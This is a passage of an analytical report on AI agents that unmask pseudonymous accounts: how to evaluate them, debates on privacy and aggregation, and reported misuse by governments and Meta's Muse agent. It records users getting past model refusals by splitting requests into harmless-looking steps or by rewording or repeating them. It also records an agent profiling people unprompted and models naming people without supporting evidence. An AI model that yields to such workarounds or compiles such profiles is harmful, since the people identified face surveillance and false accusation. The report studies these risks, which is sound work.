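A good evaluation would combine at least two of these. Split histories are plentiful enough to measure rare errors, and tests with volunteers can show whether the results hold for accounts that people really kept separate.

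### When most accounts have no match

In most tests so far, every person the system looked for was in the candidate pool. A system that never abstains can do well on such a test, but in real use it would name the wrong person whenever an account's owner isn't in the pool.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that takes this into account:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

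Here π is the base rate, the share of queries that have a true match. TPR, the true positive rate, is recall. FMR is the share of matchable queries for which the system names the wrong person. (In face matching, FMR means an error rate per comparison.) FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unmatchable queries for which the system names anyone. The fraction is the number of correct names divided by the number of all names given.

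Suppose π is 0.01, TPR is 0.5, FMR is 0.02 and FPIR is 0.005, and the system searches for the owners of 10,000 accounts. Only 100 of them have a match. The system names 50 of those correctly and 2 wrongly. It also names someone for 0.5% of the other 9,900, which adds 49.5 wrong names on average:

precision = 50 / (50 + 2 + 49.5) = 49%

With a base rate of 100%, the same system would have a precision of 96%. To reach 90% precision at the lower base rate, it would have to cut its false positive identification rate from one in 200 to about one in 2,800 without losing any recall.

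The base rate also depends on where a search starts. Suppose ten of the 40 employees at Ilse's hospital have accounts on the rowing forum, which has 20,000 accounts, and the manager's system has the error rates above. If the manager looks for each employee's account, the system finds five correctly and makes about 0.35 mistakes, so its precision is 93%. If the manager starts with each account and looks for its owner among the employees, the system finds the same five but also wrongly matches about 100 strangers' accounts to employees, so its precision is about 5%. The real error rates would differ between the two searches, since a pool of 40 offers fewer chances for a false match than a pool of 20,000, but they would have to differ enormously to make the two precisions equal.

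### One match in ten thousand

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues used this formula to support their claim that, even if only one query in 10,000 has a match, their systems find at least 9% of the people who can be found, at 90% precision.

At that base rate, 100 in a million queries have a match, and a system with 9% recall names nine of them correctly. To reach 90% precision, it can give only one wrong name across all million queries. Its FPIR must therefore be about one in a million, even if it never picks the wrong person when a match exists.

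The test had 5,000 unmatched queries. If the system had named someone for one of them, the estimated FPIR would have been one in 5,000, or 200 wrong names per million queries against nine correct ones, a precision of about 4%. The published figure is therefore possible only if the system named nobody for any of the 5,000.

When the FPIR is exactly zero, π drops out of the formula, so the calculated precision is the same whether π is one in ten thousand or one in ten billion. This would explain why recall in the study's chart levels off at around 9% instead of continuing to fall.

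No errors in 5,000 tries doesn't mean the true error rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of no errors in n tries would be (1 − p)^n. For 5,000 tries, that chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0006. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n tries without an error.

At an FPIR of 0.0006, a million queries would produce about 600 wrong names and nine correct ones, so precision would be 1.5%. The test is compatible with a precision of either 1.5% or 90%. It can support a claim of 9% recall at 90% precision only if at least about one query in 18 has a match and the system almost never gives a wrong name for those queries.

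The paper's appendix derives the formula and adds a chart for 99% precision, but it has no confidence interval for the FPIR either. Lermen and colleagues do give intervals for several other results. They acknowledge that the results vary a lot at low base rates, which is one reason they left their strongest system out of this part of the study.

Another result in the appendix makes the claim harder to accept. Lermen and colleagues ranked 10,000 queries, half of them with a match, by how similar the closest candidate was. The simpler of the two systems in the low-base-rate test used this same similarity to decide when to abstain. The ranking was barely better than random at separating queries with a match from those without. Yet 9% recall with no false names means that about 450 matched queries scored higher than all 5,000 unmatched ones.

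Showing that the FPIR is below one in a million would take about three million unmatched queries with no errors. Even at one cent each, they would cost $30,000. This doesn't undermine the results at a base rate of 100%, but the one-in-10,000 figure is a conjecture, and Lermen and colleagues use the same word for the conclusion they draw from it.

### What the model already knew

A model's training data may include the answers to a test, a problem researchers call contamination. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training data includes Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn profiles. They can't check, because companies rarely disclose what they train on. They also argue that memorisation would not reduce the threat, since a real attacker would benefit from it too. That is true for people whose posts are in the training data, but a score that depends on memorisation is a poor guide to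 how well the model would identify anyone else.

Testers can estimate how much a model relies on memory by running every case twice, once with web search off and once with it on, as Wen and Li did with their invented interviews. Using new material only partly rules out memory. A post that Ilse writes tomorrow can't be in any existing model's training data, but ten years of her older posts may be.

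Web search adds another kind of contamination, because the agent may find the answers online. In the Hacker News test, the public profiles that linked to people's LinkedIn pages were presumably still up while the agent searched. The agent worked from summaries rather than the original posts, so it couldn't search for an exact sentence, but a stricter test would also block those profiles and check the search log for visits to them.

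Testers who send unpublished photos to a company's server have to rely on the company not to train on them. They should get a written promise that it won't, and hold back some photos for testing later models.

### Could not, would not, or was not sure

An agent that names nobody may have lacked the ability, judged the evidence too weak, or refused because the request looked harmful. Tests often mix up these very different results. Lermen and colleagues report that their agent named nobody for 22 of the 33 scientists, but they count refusals and abstentions together. If many of the 22 were refusals, a more compliant model might have identified far more than nine people.

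*PrivacyPeek* (2026) shows how this can distort a comparison. It measured how often ten agents collected data their task did not require. The rate was 7% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the small model completed only 54% of its tasks, compared with 86% for Claude. Counting only completed tasks raised the rate for every agent. A low rate can therefore mean that an agent refused or got stuck, and it may be a poor measure of how the agent handles data when it succeeds.

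A fair evaluation needs two separate tests. The first measures what a model can do with good tools, a generous budget, carefully tuned instructions and, if the developer will provide one, a version that doesn't refuse. The set-up affects the score a lot. In the LinkedIn test, letting the checking model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36% to 45%. In Di Gisi and colleagues' photo test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 46% and 63% depending on how the researchers worded the request, though with so few photos some of that difference may be chance.

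The second test measures how the standard product responds to ordinary customers. It should include blunt requests, politely disguised ones, and harmless tasks that happen to involve personal records, since Ko and colleagues found that wording alone could completely change GPT-5's behaviour. It should also include requests split into innocent-looking steps, which is how Li got past the safeguards when identifying scientists from their interviews.

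The difference between the two scores shows how much protection the refusals provide. For a model with downloadable weights, the first score matters more, because users can often remove the refusals.

### Which people to compare it with

The right human comparison depends on the question. Testers should compare AI with private investigators if they want to know whether it can replace them. To learn whether it makes an angry former partner more dangerous, they should recruit untrained people and give half of them the AI agent. The second comparison is more relevant to most of the harms in this field, but the main studies have concentrated on the first.

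Time limits can determine the result. Paleka and colleagues stopped after about four hours. Testers could instead record each investigator's answers after one, four and twelve hours and compare that curve with the agent's results at several budgets. If the investigators are still improving at twelve hours, the agent's lead may only be in speed.

The people also need realistic tools, which today include AI. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* had two human groups, one that searched without AI and one that used a chat assistant and checked its suggestions. But each group searched for a different five scholars, so a difference between the groups could come from the scholars. A better design would have every group search for every target, with different people searching each time so that nobody looks for the same target twice.

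The format of the questions can also favour one side. Multiple-choice quizzes, like the security quiz on which GPT-4o beat human experts, suit models well, but people investigating a break-in don't have four possible answers to choose from.

When comparing costs, testers should include the time it takes to check the answers. If an agent makes 100 attempts at $2 each and gives 50 names, 40 of them correct, each correct name costs $5. Spending $10 worth of time checking each of the 50 names raises that to $17.50. The higher figure applies to a newspaper, which has to check the names, but may not apply to a stalker.

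### A test that someone could run

Palmieri and colleagues found no standard, open test for comparing AI systems in open-source investigation. The design below could work, and its numbers are suggestions.

The testers invite randomly chosen members of the public, aiming for 300 paid volunteers. Each volunteer privately tells the testers about a pseudonymous account and supplies a few unpublished photos. The testers score five tasks separately: locating photos, linking accounts, naming an account's owner, recognising an author and compiling a dossier. The linking task also uses several thousand split account histories, because 300 people are too few to measure rare errors. Testing incident attribution would need a separate set of cases with confirmed culprits.

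The testers remove the right answer from the pool in half of the linking cases. How many of these cases they need depends on the claim they want to make. The system in the earlier example needed an FPIR below one in 2,800 to reach 90% precision at a base rate of 1%. By the rule of three, testers would need about 8,400 unmatched cases without an error to show this, and more if the system makes any errors.

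Each attempt ends in one of five ways: a correct name, a wrong name, an abstention, a refusal, or an exhausted budget. The testers publish all five counts, along with precision at several base rates.

The agent also states how confident it is in each name. Its answers are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the names it gives with 90% confidence are correct. One common measure is the Brier score, where the result is 1 for a correct name and 0 for a wrong one:

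Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

A wrong name adds 0.81 to the sum if the agent was 90% confident, but only 0.09 if it was 30% confident. Lower scores are better, so the measure penalizes confident accusations of the wrong person. Testers should report it next to recall, since an agent could get a good score by making only easy guesses.

Testers should weight the errors in a dossier by how serious they are. They should agree on the weights before they see any results, preferably with people who have been the subject of such reports. Mistaking a cat for a sister might count as 1, a wrong home address as 10 and a false accusation of a crime as 100. A single error rate would treat all these mistakes alike, and even such rates are scarce. Palmieri and colleagues found only one open-source investigation system whose developers had measured how often its output contained invented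 information across the whole process. The rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce.

Suppose one system makes 300 trivial errors in 100 dossiers, and another makes 100 trivial errors and five false accusations. If a false accusation counts as 100 trivial errors, the second system has a weighted error total of 600, compared with 300 for the first, even though it makes about a third as many errors. True findings should be counted separately, because a correct home address can do more damage than a wrong one.

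Volunteers can't consent on behalf of other people, including their relatives. Antipov reports that one dossier in Paleka and colleagues' study contained information about a relative who had been in a psychiatric institution. The testers could forbid the agent from starting new searches on relatives, or recruit whole households. Every name the agent gives in an unmatched case belongs to someone outside the test. The testers should count these people, delete their names and never contact them.

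Testers have to repeat the test with each major model, including ones that look like minor updates, since a new model can be worse at one task and much better at another. Each round should include some new cases and one old model whose weights the testers hold. If the old model's score also changes, the cause is probably the web or the search engine, not progress in AI. The old model shouldn't be one that only its developer can run, because the developer may withdraw it.

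The testers can safely publish the scores, the error rates with confidence intervals, the costs and the rules for choosing cases. They should withhold the agent, its instructions and tool settings, the real profiles, and the evidence behind any identification, since a few details of that evidence could identify the person again. Lermen and colleagues withheld their matching code and processed data for similar reasons, while Ko and colleagues released the code for their benchmark, which contains only invented people. Withholding so much makes the results hard to check, so an outside evaluator with no stake in the outcome should rerun a sample of the cases on the testers' computers.

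## Whether assembling public facts can violate privacy

Researchers who test these abilities keep people's profiles secret, although most of the facts in them were already public. They assume that exposing the combination would do harm. Many people would agree, but it isn't obvious why, since Ilse posted most of the facts herself and a stranger can read them together without breaking into anything.

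The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this kind of harm aggregation. An argument that it can wrong someone runs as follows:

1. People share facts about themselves expecting them to stay scattered.
2. The effort of combining the facts used to keep them scattered.
3. Together, the facts reveal things that no single one did.
4. AI removes the effort.
5. So using AI to combine public facts can wrong a person, even if every source was public.

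The first four statements are factual, but the conclusion is moral, so the argument is missing a step. A village may be quiet only because no road leads to it. Someone who builds a road ends the quiet but doesn't necessarily wrong the villagers, who may never have had a right to be hard to reach. The argument therefore also has to show that people have some right to the protection they had when public facts were hard to assemble, and most of the dispute is about whether they do.

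### How well the premises hold up

Most people have probably never formed an expectation about whether facts about them will stay scattered. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report on AI geolocation, argues that most people don't know that widely available tools can locate their photos even without GPS data. People rely on obscurity much as they rely on a bridge, without thinking about it. The premise also leaves out facts that other people publish. Ilse's complaint is stronger because she posted neither the regatta results nor her brother's page, so nobody can answer that she chose to share them.

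The effort needed to find public records never protected everyone equally. The Society of American Archivists' entry *practical obscurity* lists the old barriers as travel, the passage of time and poor indexing, and notes that putting records online lowers them. Even before that, someone with a rich enemy, or an obsessive one with spare time, had little protection. The barriers mainly kept out curious people who would not have paid an investigator to look into a neighbour.

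The claim that facts reveal more in combination is the best supported of the four, as the work on birth dates and zip codes shows. But it doesn't fully cover the photo from Ilse's window. The photo is a single fact about her, and the model combines it only with general knowledge about rivers and buildings. Privacy International is concerned that a model can turn an ordinary photo into sensitive personal information, so the claim should also cover inference from a single fact.

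Lermen and colleagues conclude that, because AI removes the effort of assembling facts, the practical obscurity of pseudonymous users "no longer holds". That is too strong for people who leave few traces. Wen and Li, for instance, could match only a small share of Anthropic's interviewees. The argument is only that combining facts *can* wrong someone, so it can still hold, but it applies to fewer people than the headline results suggest.

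### Charles Medico's criminal record

The US Supreme Court recognised an interest in obscurity in a case about four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had said that organised crime figures dominated the family's company. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the men's rap sheets, its summaries of their arrests and convictions. The FBI released three of the men's rap sheets after their deaths but refused to release any record of the fourth, Charles Medico. The lawsuit took ten years to resolve, according to the Reporters Committee.

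In *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the requesters' argument that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose because the events on his rap sheet were already public. The Court called this a "cramped notion of personal privacy" and saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place.

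The 1989 ruling comes closest to supplying the missing step when it discusses an earlier case about air force cadets. Their academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 noticeboards, usually without names, and law students later asked for copies. The Court let a lower court remove further identifying details, because old colleagues might recognise a cadet whose case they had forgotten or never connected with him. In 1989 the judges reasoned that ordinary people have a similar interest in the forgotten parts of their criminal history. On this view, people can have an interest in keeping facts about themselves obscure, even if those facts became obscure by accident.

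The ruling, however, concerned only what a federal agency must release under the freedom-of-information law. It gave Medico no claim against a reporter who collected records from one courthouse after another. An AI agent that reads public pages is in the same position as that reporter.

The reasoning also depended partly on the information being hard to get. If an agent could compile the same summary in an afternoon, a requester could argue that no obscurity remained to protect. The Court largely closed off that argument for rap sheets by holding, as Justice Department guidance explains, that the interest in their obscurity "will always be high" and that agencies may withhold them as a category. Other compilations are not guaranteed the same protection.

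### Who has a claim over a public fact?

The most direct objection is that assembling public facts doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Three months after the Medico decision, the same court ruled for a Florida newspaper that had printed a rape victim's full name from a police report. If the state could not punish the paper for truthfully printing that one fact, it is hard to see why a collection of milder facts should be worse. Historians, biographers and journalists combine public facts all the time. And nobody can say whether reading about Ilse becomes a violation at the third fact or the thirtieth.

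The newspaper's legal victory doesn't show that it treated the woman well, since people have a legal right to do many things that wrong others. Acts that are each permitted can also add up to a wrong. Anyone may glance at Ilse in the street, but someone who follows her for a month and writes down where she goes has done something worse than glance at her many times. Her complaint is about what the whole record lets someone know and do, and it doesn't depend on her owning the fact that she was at the bakery on Tuesday.

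This reply leaves open where to draw the line. American judges have faced that question under the mosaic theory, which concerns the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts government searches. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* compares each piece of data to a tile, which shows little until someone sees the whole picture. Courts that apply the theory ask whether the police have collected so much data that the total intrudes on privacy, even if no single piece does. They have struggled to decide how much data that takes.

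The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a credit union robbery in Virginia. To find the robber, police obtained a warrant for anonymised location data on every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Officers narrowed the list in stages, and Google provided more data on the remaining phones before finally naming three people, including Okello Chatrie. Google's records could place a phone to within about 20 metres, every two minutes or so.

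The government argued that a couple of hours of someone's movements revealed too little to count as a search. The Court had ruled in 2018 that obtaining a longer record was a search, and six of the nine justices now agreed that obtaining this shorter one was too. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that the justices did not decide whether this warrant was valid, and that the ruling may affect other searches of large databases, such as requests for everyone who typed a certain phrase into Google.

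Stevens & Lee think the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice, because courts no longer need to decide how much data is too much if two hours of it is enough. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* calls it a modest extension of the 2018 ruling that removes its time limit. On either reading, the result is awkward for the argument from aggregation, because the Court avoided the question of quantity by protecting phone location records however few the police take. Protecting race results and remarks about cat insulin in the same way would make ordinary reading suspect.

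The ruling also restrains only the government, and the records in *Chatrie* were never public. It doesn't follow that a police officer who asks an agent to read Ilse's forum posts is conducting a search, still less that her manager is. But part of the reasoning carries over. One reason the majority gave for protection was that police could reconstruct anyone's past movements with no real effort, which is very close to the premise about AI.

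### The investigators and brokers who came first

Private investigators have looked people up for generations, and data brokers sell personal details in bulk. If Ilse's manager could buy her address for a few dollars, it seems odd to say the manager wrongs her by asking an agent to work it out.

But a long-standing practice can still be wrong. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* investigates a surveillance system that uses location data from advertising and gives US immigration authorities access to data on hundreds of millions of people. Citizen Lab considers such systems a serious threat to privacy and civil liberties. The Committee to Protect Journalists cites a June 2026 study that found "significant legal gaps and ambiguities" in European and American laws on commercially sourced data. Given those gaps, the open operation of data brokers is weak evidence that the public has accepted what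 they do.

Private investigators are a better comparison, because most people accept them. They charge enough that a client needs a fairly strong reason to hire one, and they can turn away a man who seems obsessed with his former wife. An agent that costs a few dollars and rarely refuses lacks both checks. The objection is still partly right, because if a broker already sells Ilse's address, an agent that finds it adds little to the wrong. The agent matters most for facts that nobody sells, such as that the rowing account is hers.

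Google made a similar defence, arguing that it merely pointed to what others had published. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, the notices still appeared in searches for his name. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person in his position could have the links removed from the results for his name, even if the newspaper lawfully kept the notices online. The judges reasoned that such results give a structured overview of a person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together.

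That comes close to accepting the argument from aggregation against a private company. An AI service that answers a question about a named person with a dossier provides an even more structured overview, so the reasoning plausibly extends to it. However, the remedy covers only searches on a name, and it does not apply if the public has a strong enough interest in the information, for example because of the person's role in public life. The source also stays online, so an agent could still find the notice by searching for property auctions in the town rather than for the man.

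### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a more general account of what goes wrong in such cases, based on her theory of contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. For example, a doctor may share what a patient says about an illness with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. A flow is described by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the terms on which it passes, and a change in any of these can break a norm.

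Here is what changes if a former partner uses an agent to locate Ilse's window photo:

| | On the rowing forum | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ilse | The agent |
| Recipient | Other rowers | A former partner |
| Subject | Ilse | Ilse |
| Information | A view of the river | Her address |
| Terms | Offered in conversation | Taken without asking |

Only the subject stays the same. This supplies the argument's missing step by basing Ilse's claim on the norms under which she shared the photo, which are a better foundation than the fact that searching happened to be slow in the past. It also avoids the question of how many facts are too many, since one photo can be enough.

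The norms can be hard to determine. An open forum has readers who never post, and some of its members may think that anything on it is free to use. Existing norms can also be bad, as when everyone in an office keeps quiet about a bullying manager. Nissenbaum therefore treats a broken norm as a reason for suspicion, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Reasonable people may disagree about that, so contextual integrity gives no mechanical test of what an AI system may infer, although researchers have begun to build benchmarks from it.

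### Inference as thought

Suppose another rower reads Ilse's remark about staff prices and concludes that she is a veterinary nurse. Nobody has followed her, questioned her or opened anything of hers. A rule against drawing that conclusion would forbid attentive reading, and it shouldn't matter much whether the reader used a model.

The objection seems right about that rower. A conclusion that stays in one person's head does little to Ilse, and a right to control what others think of her would be oppressive. But a system that profiles 20,000 forum accounts puts its inferences about her in a file, which the system's owner can search, copy and sell to people who have never read the forum.

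European data-protection law largely follows this distinction. The EU's GDPR, like the UK's version, covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person and has no general exception for public facts. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate, so opinions count as well as facts. False statements about a person count too. However, the court had ruled in 2014 that the legal analysis in an immigrant's file was not itself personal data.

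A company that records "probably a veterinary nurse" beside Ilse's handle may therefore need a legal basis for doing so, would normally have to tell her, and would have to correct the entry if it was wrong. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to mark such AI outputs in their records as statistically informed guesses.

Whether the handle makes her identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify her. The factors listed in the GDPR's preamble include the cost and time involved and the technology available. Practical obscurity is therefore part of the definition of personal data, and its decline helps her here, because more pseudonymous posts should count as personal data as the price of unmasking an account falls to a few dollars.

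Stricter rules cover sensitive traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation. In 2022 the Court of Justice applied them to a Lithuanian register that published the names of people's partners, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Guidelines that EU regulators have endorsed also count such traits as sensitive data when a company infers them from ordinary information. Under the ICO's guidance, an incidental educated guess may fall outside the stricter rules, but a trait that an organisation sets out to infer or uses to treat someone differently does not.

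The largest gap concerns private individuals, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly, and has denied it to a Swedish woman who wrote about fellow church volunteers on a public web page and to a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. Someone who publishes a dossier online would probably be denied it too. A person who has an agent compile one and shows it to nobody has a better case, though a court might disagree if the purpose was to harass. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the tool.

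### Adapting to exposure

In 1890 two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, warned that snapshot cameras and gossip columns were invading private life. People got used to cameras, and they may also adapt to AI by posting less or keeping separate accounts. If everyone's past becomes easy to find, an embarrassing old post may stop mattering.

This is a reasonable prediction about people who are now twelve. It helps much less with the forum posts Ilse began writing ten years ago, which others may have copied, or with what her brother posts next week. A more forgiving public would also not protect someone hiding from a violent partner.

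Adapting also does harm. Privacy International warns that geolocation may discourage people from speaking freely and gathering in public. Someone who stays away from a protest because a stranger's photo might reveal their presence has adapted, but has also suffered the harm Privacy International describes. Lermen and colleagues make a related point about forums, where the posts that reveal people's identities are also what makes the communities valuable.

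### Four hard cases

A woman posts a photo of the sunset from her balcony, and a man she has blocked asks an AI model where she took it. The mosaic theory doesn't help her, because it concerns governments combining many pieces of information, and he is a private person using a single photo. Contextual integrity fits well, because people don't share sunset photos on the understanding that a particular man will use them to find their home. The GDPR's household exemption may cover him, so the law most likely to apply is the law on stalking. In England and Wales, monitoring someone's use of the internet can form part of that offence. Even if he never goes to the building, he has arguably wronged her already, because her safety now depends on his choosing to stay away.

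A reporter uses public posts to show that an anonymous account mocking asylum seekers belongs to an official who decides their claims. The premises about scattered facts and effort are as true of him as of Ilse, yet publication seems justified. A dissenting appeals judge in the Medico case drew the relevant distinction, that the public may have no interest in an inconspicuous neighbour's rap sheet but a significant interest in a high official's. If the account instead exposed mistreatment of asylum seekers, using the same method to identify the official behind it would probably wrong that official. The argument from aggregation can show what the official loses, but not whether the public's reasons outweigh the loss.

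A man has told his friends, but not his family, that he is gay. A colleague gives a model the list of accounts the man follows and asks whether he is gay, and the model answers correctly. The colleague might have guessed without help, but went looking for something that was the man's to disclose, and the answer is dangerous because it is true. Telling his friends did not mean telling everyone. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this did not allow Facebook's owner to process other data about it for advertising.

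The colleague can't know in advance whether the model's guess will be right. Most men are straight, so even a fairly accurate model could be wrong about many of those it labels as gay. The argument from aggregation doesn't cover the men it mislabels, because the combined facts revealed nothing true about them, but they could still lose a job or a family over the label. They are wronged because a guess is treated as knowledge. The GDPR's rule on accuracy is a better legal tool for these cases, as is defamation law if someone publishes the claim.

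Models make the same mistake about crimes. In tests on simulated records of Allentown, Pennsylvania, *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) found that most models named people whom the records did not support. A few of the best could abstain when the evidence was too weak, but even they sometimes treated being near an incident as taking part in it, or a gun licence as a sign of guilt. If such a model named Ilse as the person who opened the breeder's kennels, she might have to say where she was at ten past three that morning, and with whom, to clear herself.

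## How governments, companies and journalists use automated investigation

If a model wrongly named Ilse, she could use a similar agent to search the public history of her accuser, whether a police officer or her manager, for about the same price as the search on her. But the police may also have her phone records, and her manager has her work emails. Much of the disagreement about who gains when investigation becomes cheap is over how much this extra access matters.

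### Two claims about who gains

One claim is that making investigation easier favours those who already have power and data. A government holds visa files and criminal records and can order a phone company to hand over more, and an AI agent makes all of it easier to search. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that AI tools can draw "incredibly detailed inferences about people" from data the government collects.

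The opposite claim is that cheaper investigation most helps those who could not afford it before. Powerful institutions could always afford investigators. An agent may save a ministry money by doing the work of its fifty analysts, but it lets a newsroom with two reporters take on investigations it never could before.

Several kinds of evidence would help decide between the two:

- how much more often the same agent succeeds when it can search private records as well as public ones;
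- how many investigations small newsrooms and citizens' groups complete with these tools, compared with agencies and companies;
- how many of the findings survive checking, and who pays for the checking;
- what happens afterwards to the people identified and to those who identified them.

Nobody has collected most of the data on how governments, companies and journalists use automated investigation. The available evidence comes mostly from organisations describing their own successes or misuse by their customers, and from reporting by journalists and campaigners.

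### Surveillance with Claude

The most detailed account of government use comes from an AI company that found state-linked operators among its own customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes these surveillance cases:

| Who, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service | Building a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | The platform went into use with other models |
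| Probably a contractor for Chinese state security | Finding and recruiting informants on Uyghur armed groups in Syria | Claude declined several requests, including one for covert interrogation |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence desk | Writing dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | – |
| Users linked to Chinese police and state security | Tracking dissidents, and naming ten private citizens for "control" | Claude refused one report, but the user got a similar one by asking again |
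| Probably a contractor for Chinese government clients | Daily briefings that listed dissidents and foreign media as threats | Anthropic found a second group of accounts |
| Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Building tools to identify social media users, and choosing 39 opposition accounts from 155,216 tweets | Claude refused open requests for profiling but not many of the requests for software |
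| S2T, a commercial surveillance company, or someone acting for it | Sorting Iranian and Gulf social media users by place, group and politics | Anthropic found the project at the pilot stage |

Anthropic banned the accounts in every case. It says all of these operators used only Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not its more capable Fable or Mythos models. Most of the work was translation, sorting posts, filling in templates and writing software, which doesn't require the best model. Stronger models could still help with harder jobs, such as linking the accounts of careful people.

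In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build software that writes a dossier on any phone number, though Claude never read the dossiers itself. Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved, but at the consultant's request, the dossier component was built without that requirement. The platform could also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who used encryption. It runs on local computers with local models, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but did not stop the surveillance.

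The Chinese religious affairs desk used Claude in place of staff. Anthropic says a unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Its dossier template had sections for the target's scandals and for "grab handles", meaning leverage that officials can exploit. A template like that prompts both the operator and the model to look for something damaging about everyone. The targets included cardinals, but also private citizens, who don't have press offices.

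In the Syrian case, the operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude translated replies as they arrived and drafted answers in the local dialect. The operator looked for people with money problems or with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom Chinese police could threaten. This AI-assisted investigation led directly to pressure on the people it found.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI makes state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. That fits the first claim, although lower costs also let an agency investigate lower-priority people on the same list, who would not have justified a week of an analyst's time.

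These cases don't show how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and sees only its own customers. A report on misuse would also leave out any agency that uses AI with the supplier's permission. Anthropic attributes some cases with low or medium confidence, and outsiders can't check most of the attributions because they depend on what customers typed and uploaded.

### Agencies with permission

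Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, examines how intelligence agencies use AI, mainly in the United Kingdom. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private data, and that the tools can probably map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. These findings are tentative because Privacy International had to rely on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public remarks.

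The findings about law are firmer because laws are public. Privacy International found that even when governments regulate AI, they exempt intelligence agencies from many of the rules, citing the UK as an example. Its clearest case of searching public posts comes from the US, where the government reportedly used AI in early 2025 to review the social media accounts of foreign students, who could lose their visas under the programme, called "Catch and Revoke".

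A supplier can try to set limits where the law doesn't. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for restrictions on mass domestic surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". They failed to agree, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The word "lawful" matters because US intelligence agencies may buy data on Americans if a senior official approves.

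### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse in September 2026 as a personal agent that sends emails, books travel and shops. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers friends' dietary restrictions before sending party invitations.

According to Antipov, reporters at the news outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking Muse for lists of people in sensitive groups, including undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers, Iranian dissidents, immigration agents, and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned between 10 and 100 accounts per request. It read posts, comments and profiles on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and compared current and former usernames. It sometimes added a full name or an employer from the web.

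Former usernames are especially revealing. If Ilse had opened an Instagram account under her full name and renamed it years later, the old name could connect her to whatever she has posted since. In the tests, Muse linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner and matched a private Instagram profile to a real person. It also named someone whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of retaliation. It sometimes refused, but slightly rewording the request or just repeating it could get around the refusal.

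Antipov gives no error rate for the lists. A citizen wrongly listed as an undocumented immigrant could face the same harassment as someone listed correctly.

The test provides some of the best evidence for the first claim. Although the posts may have been public, other companies' assistants can't run a comparable search because Meta gives outsiders no general tool for searching posts on Facebook and Instagram.

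Days later WIRED reported on a second feature, which runs without a request from the user. Muse's internal instructions require it to keep a page on each important person in its user's life and to update the pages about once an hour. According to Antipov's summary of the report, a page can record where someone lives and works, how close they are to the user and what the two last argued about. The instructions forbid filling gaps with guesses. Users can delete what Muse remembers, but a friend who has never used Muse can't delete the page about them and may not know it exists.

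In November, Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Meta's AI agent, Muse, had profiled users and shown them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). The investigation doesn't establish that the reports are true, and showing users other people's bank balances is a different problem from linking public accounts.

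### Anthropic and its critics

Companies also investigate people who might threaten them. Boguslaw argued in The American Prospect in autumn 2026 that Anthropic is building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Boguslaw's evidence comes from job advertisements, a podcast interview and other news outlets.

In the podcast, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, a company that sells alerts about unfolding events, had warned his team that a protest would start early. The team had about an hour to plan another route for a visiting executive, who used a hotel's service entrance. One of the advertisements sought someone to track and investigate global threats, and listed "activism" alongside terrorism and crime.

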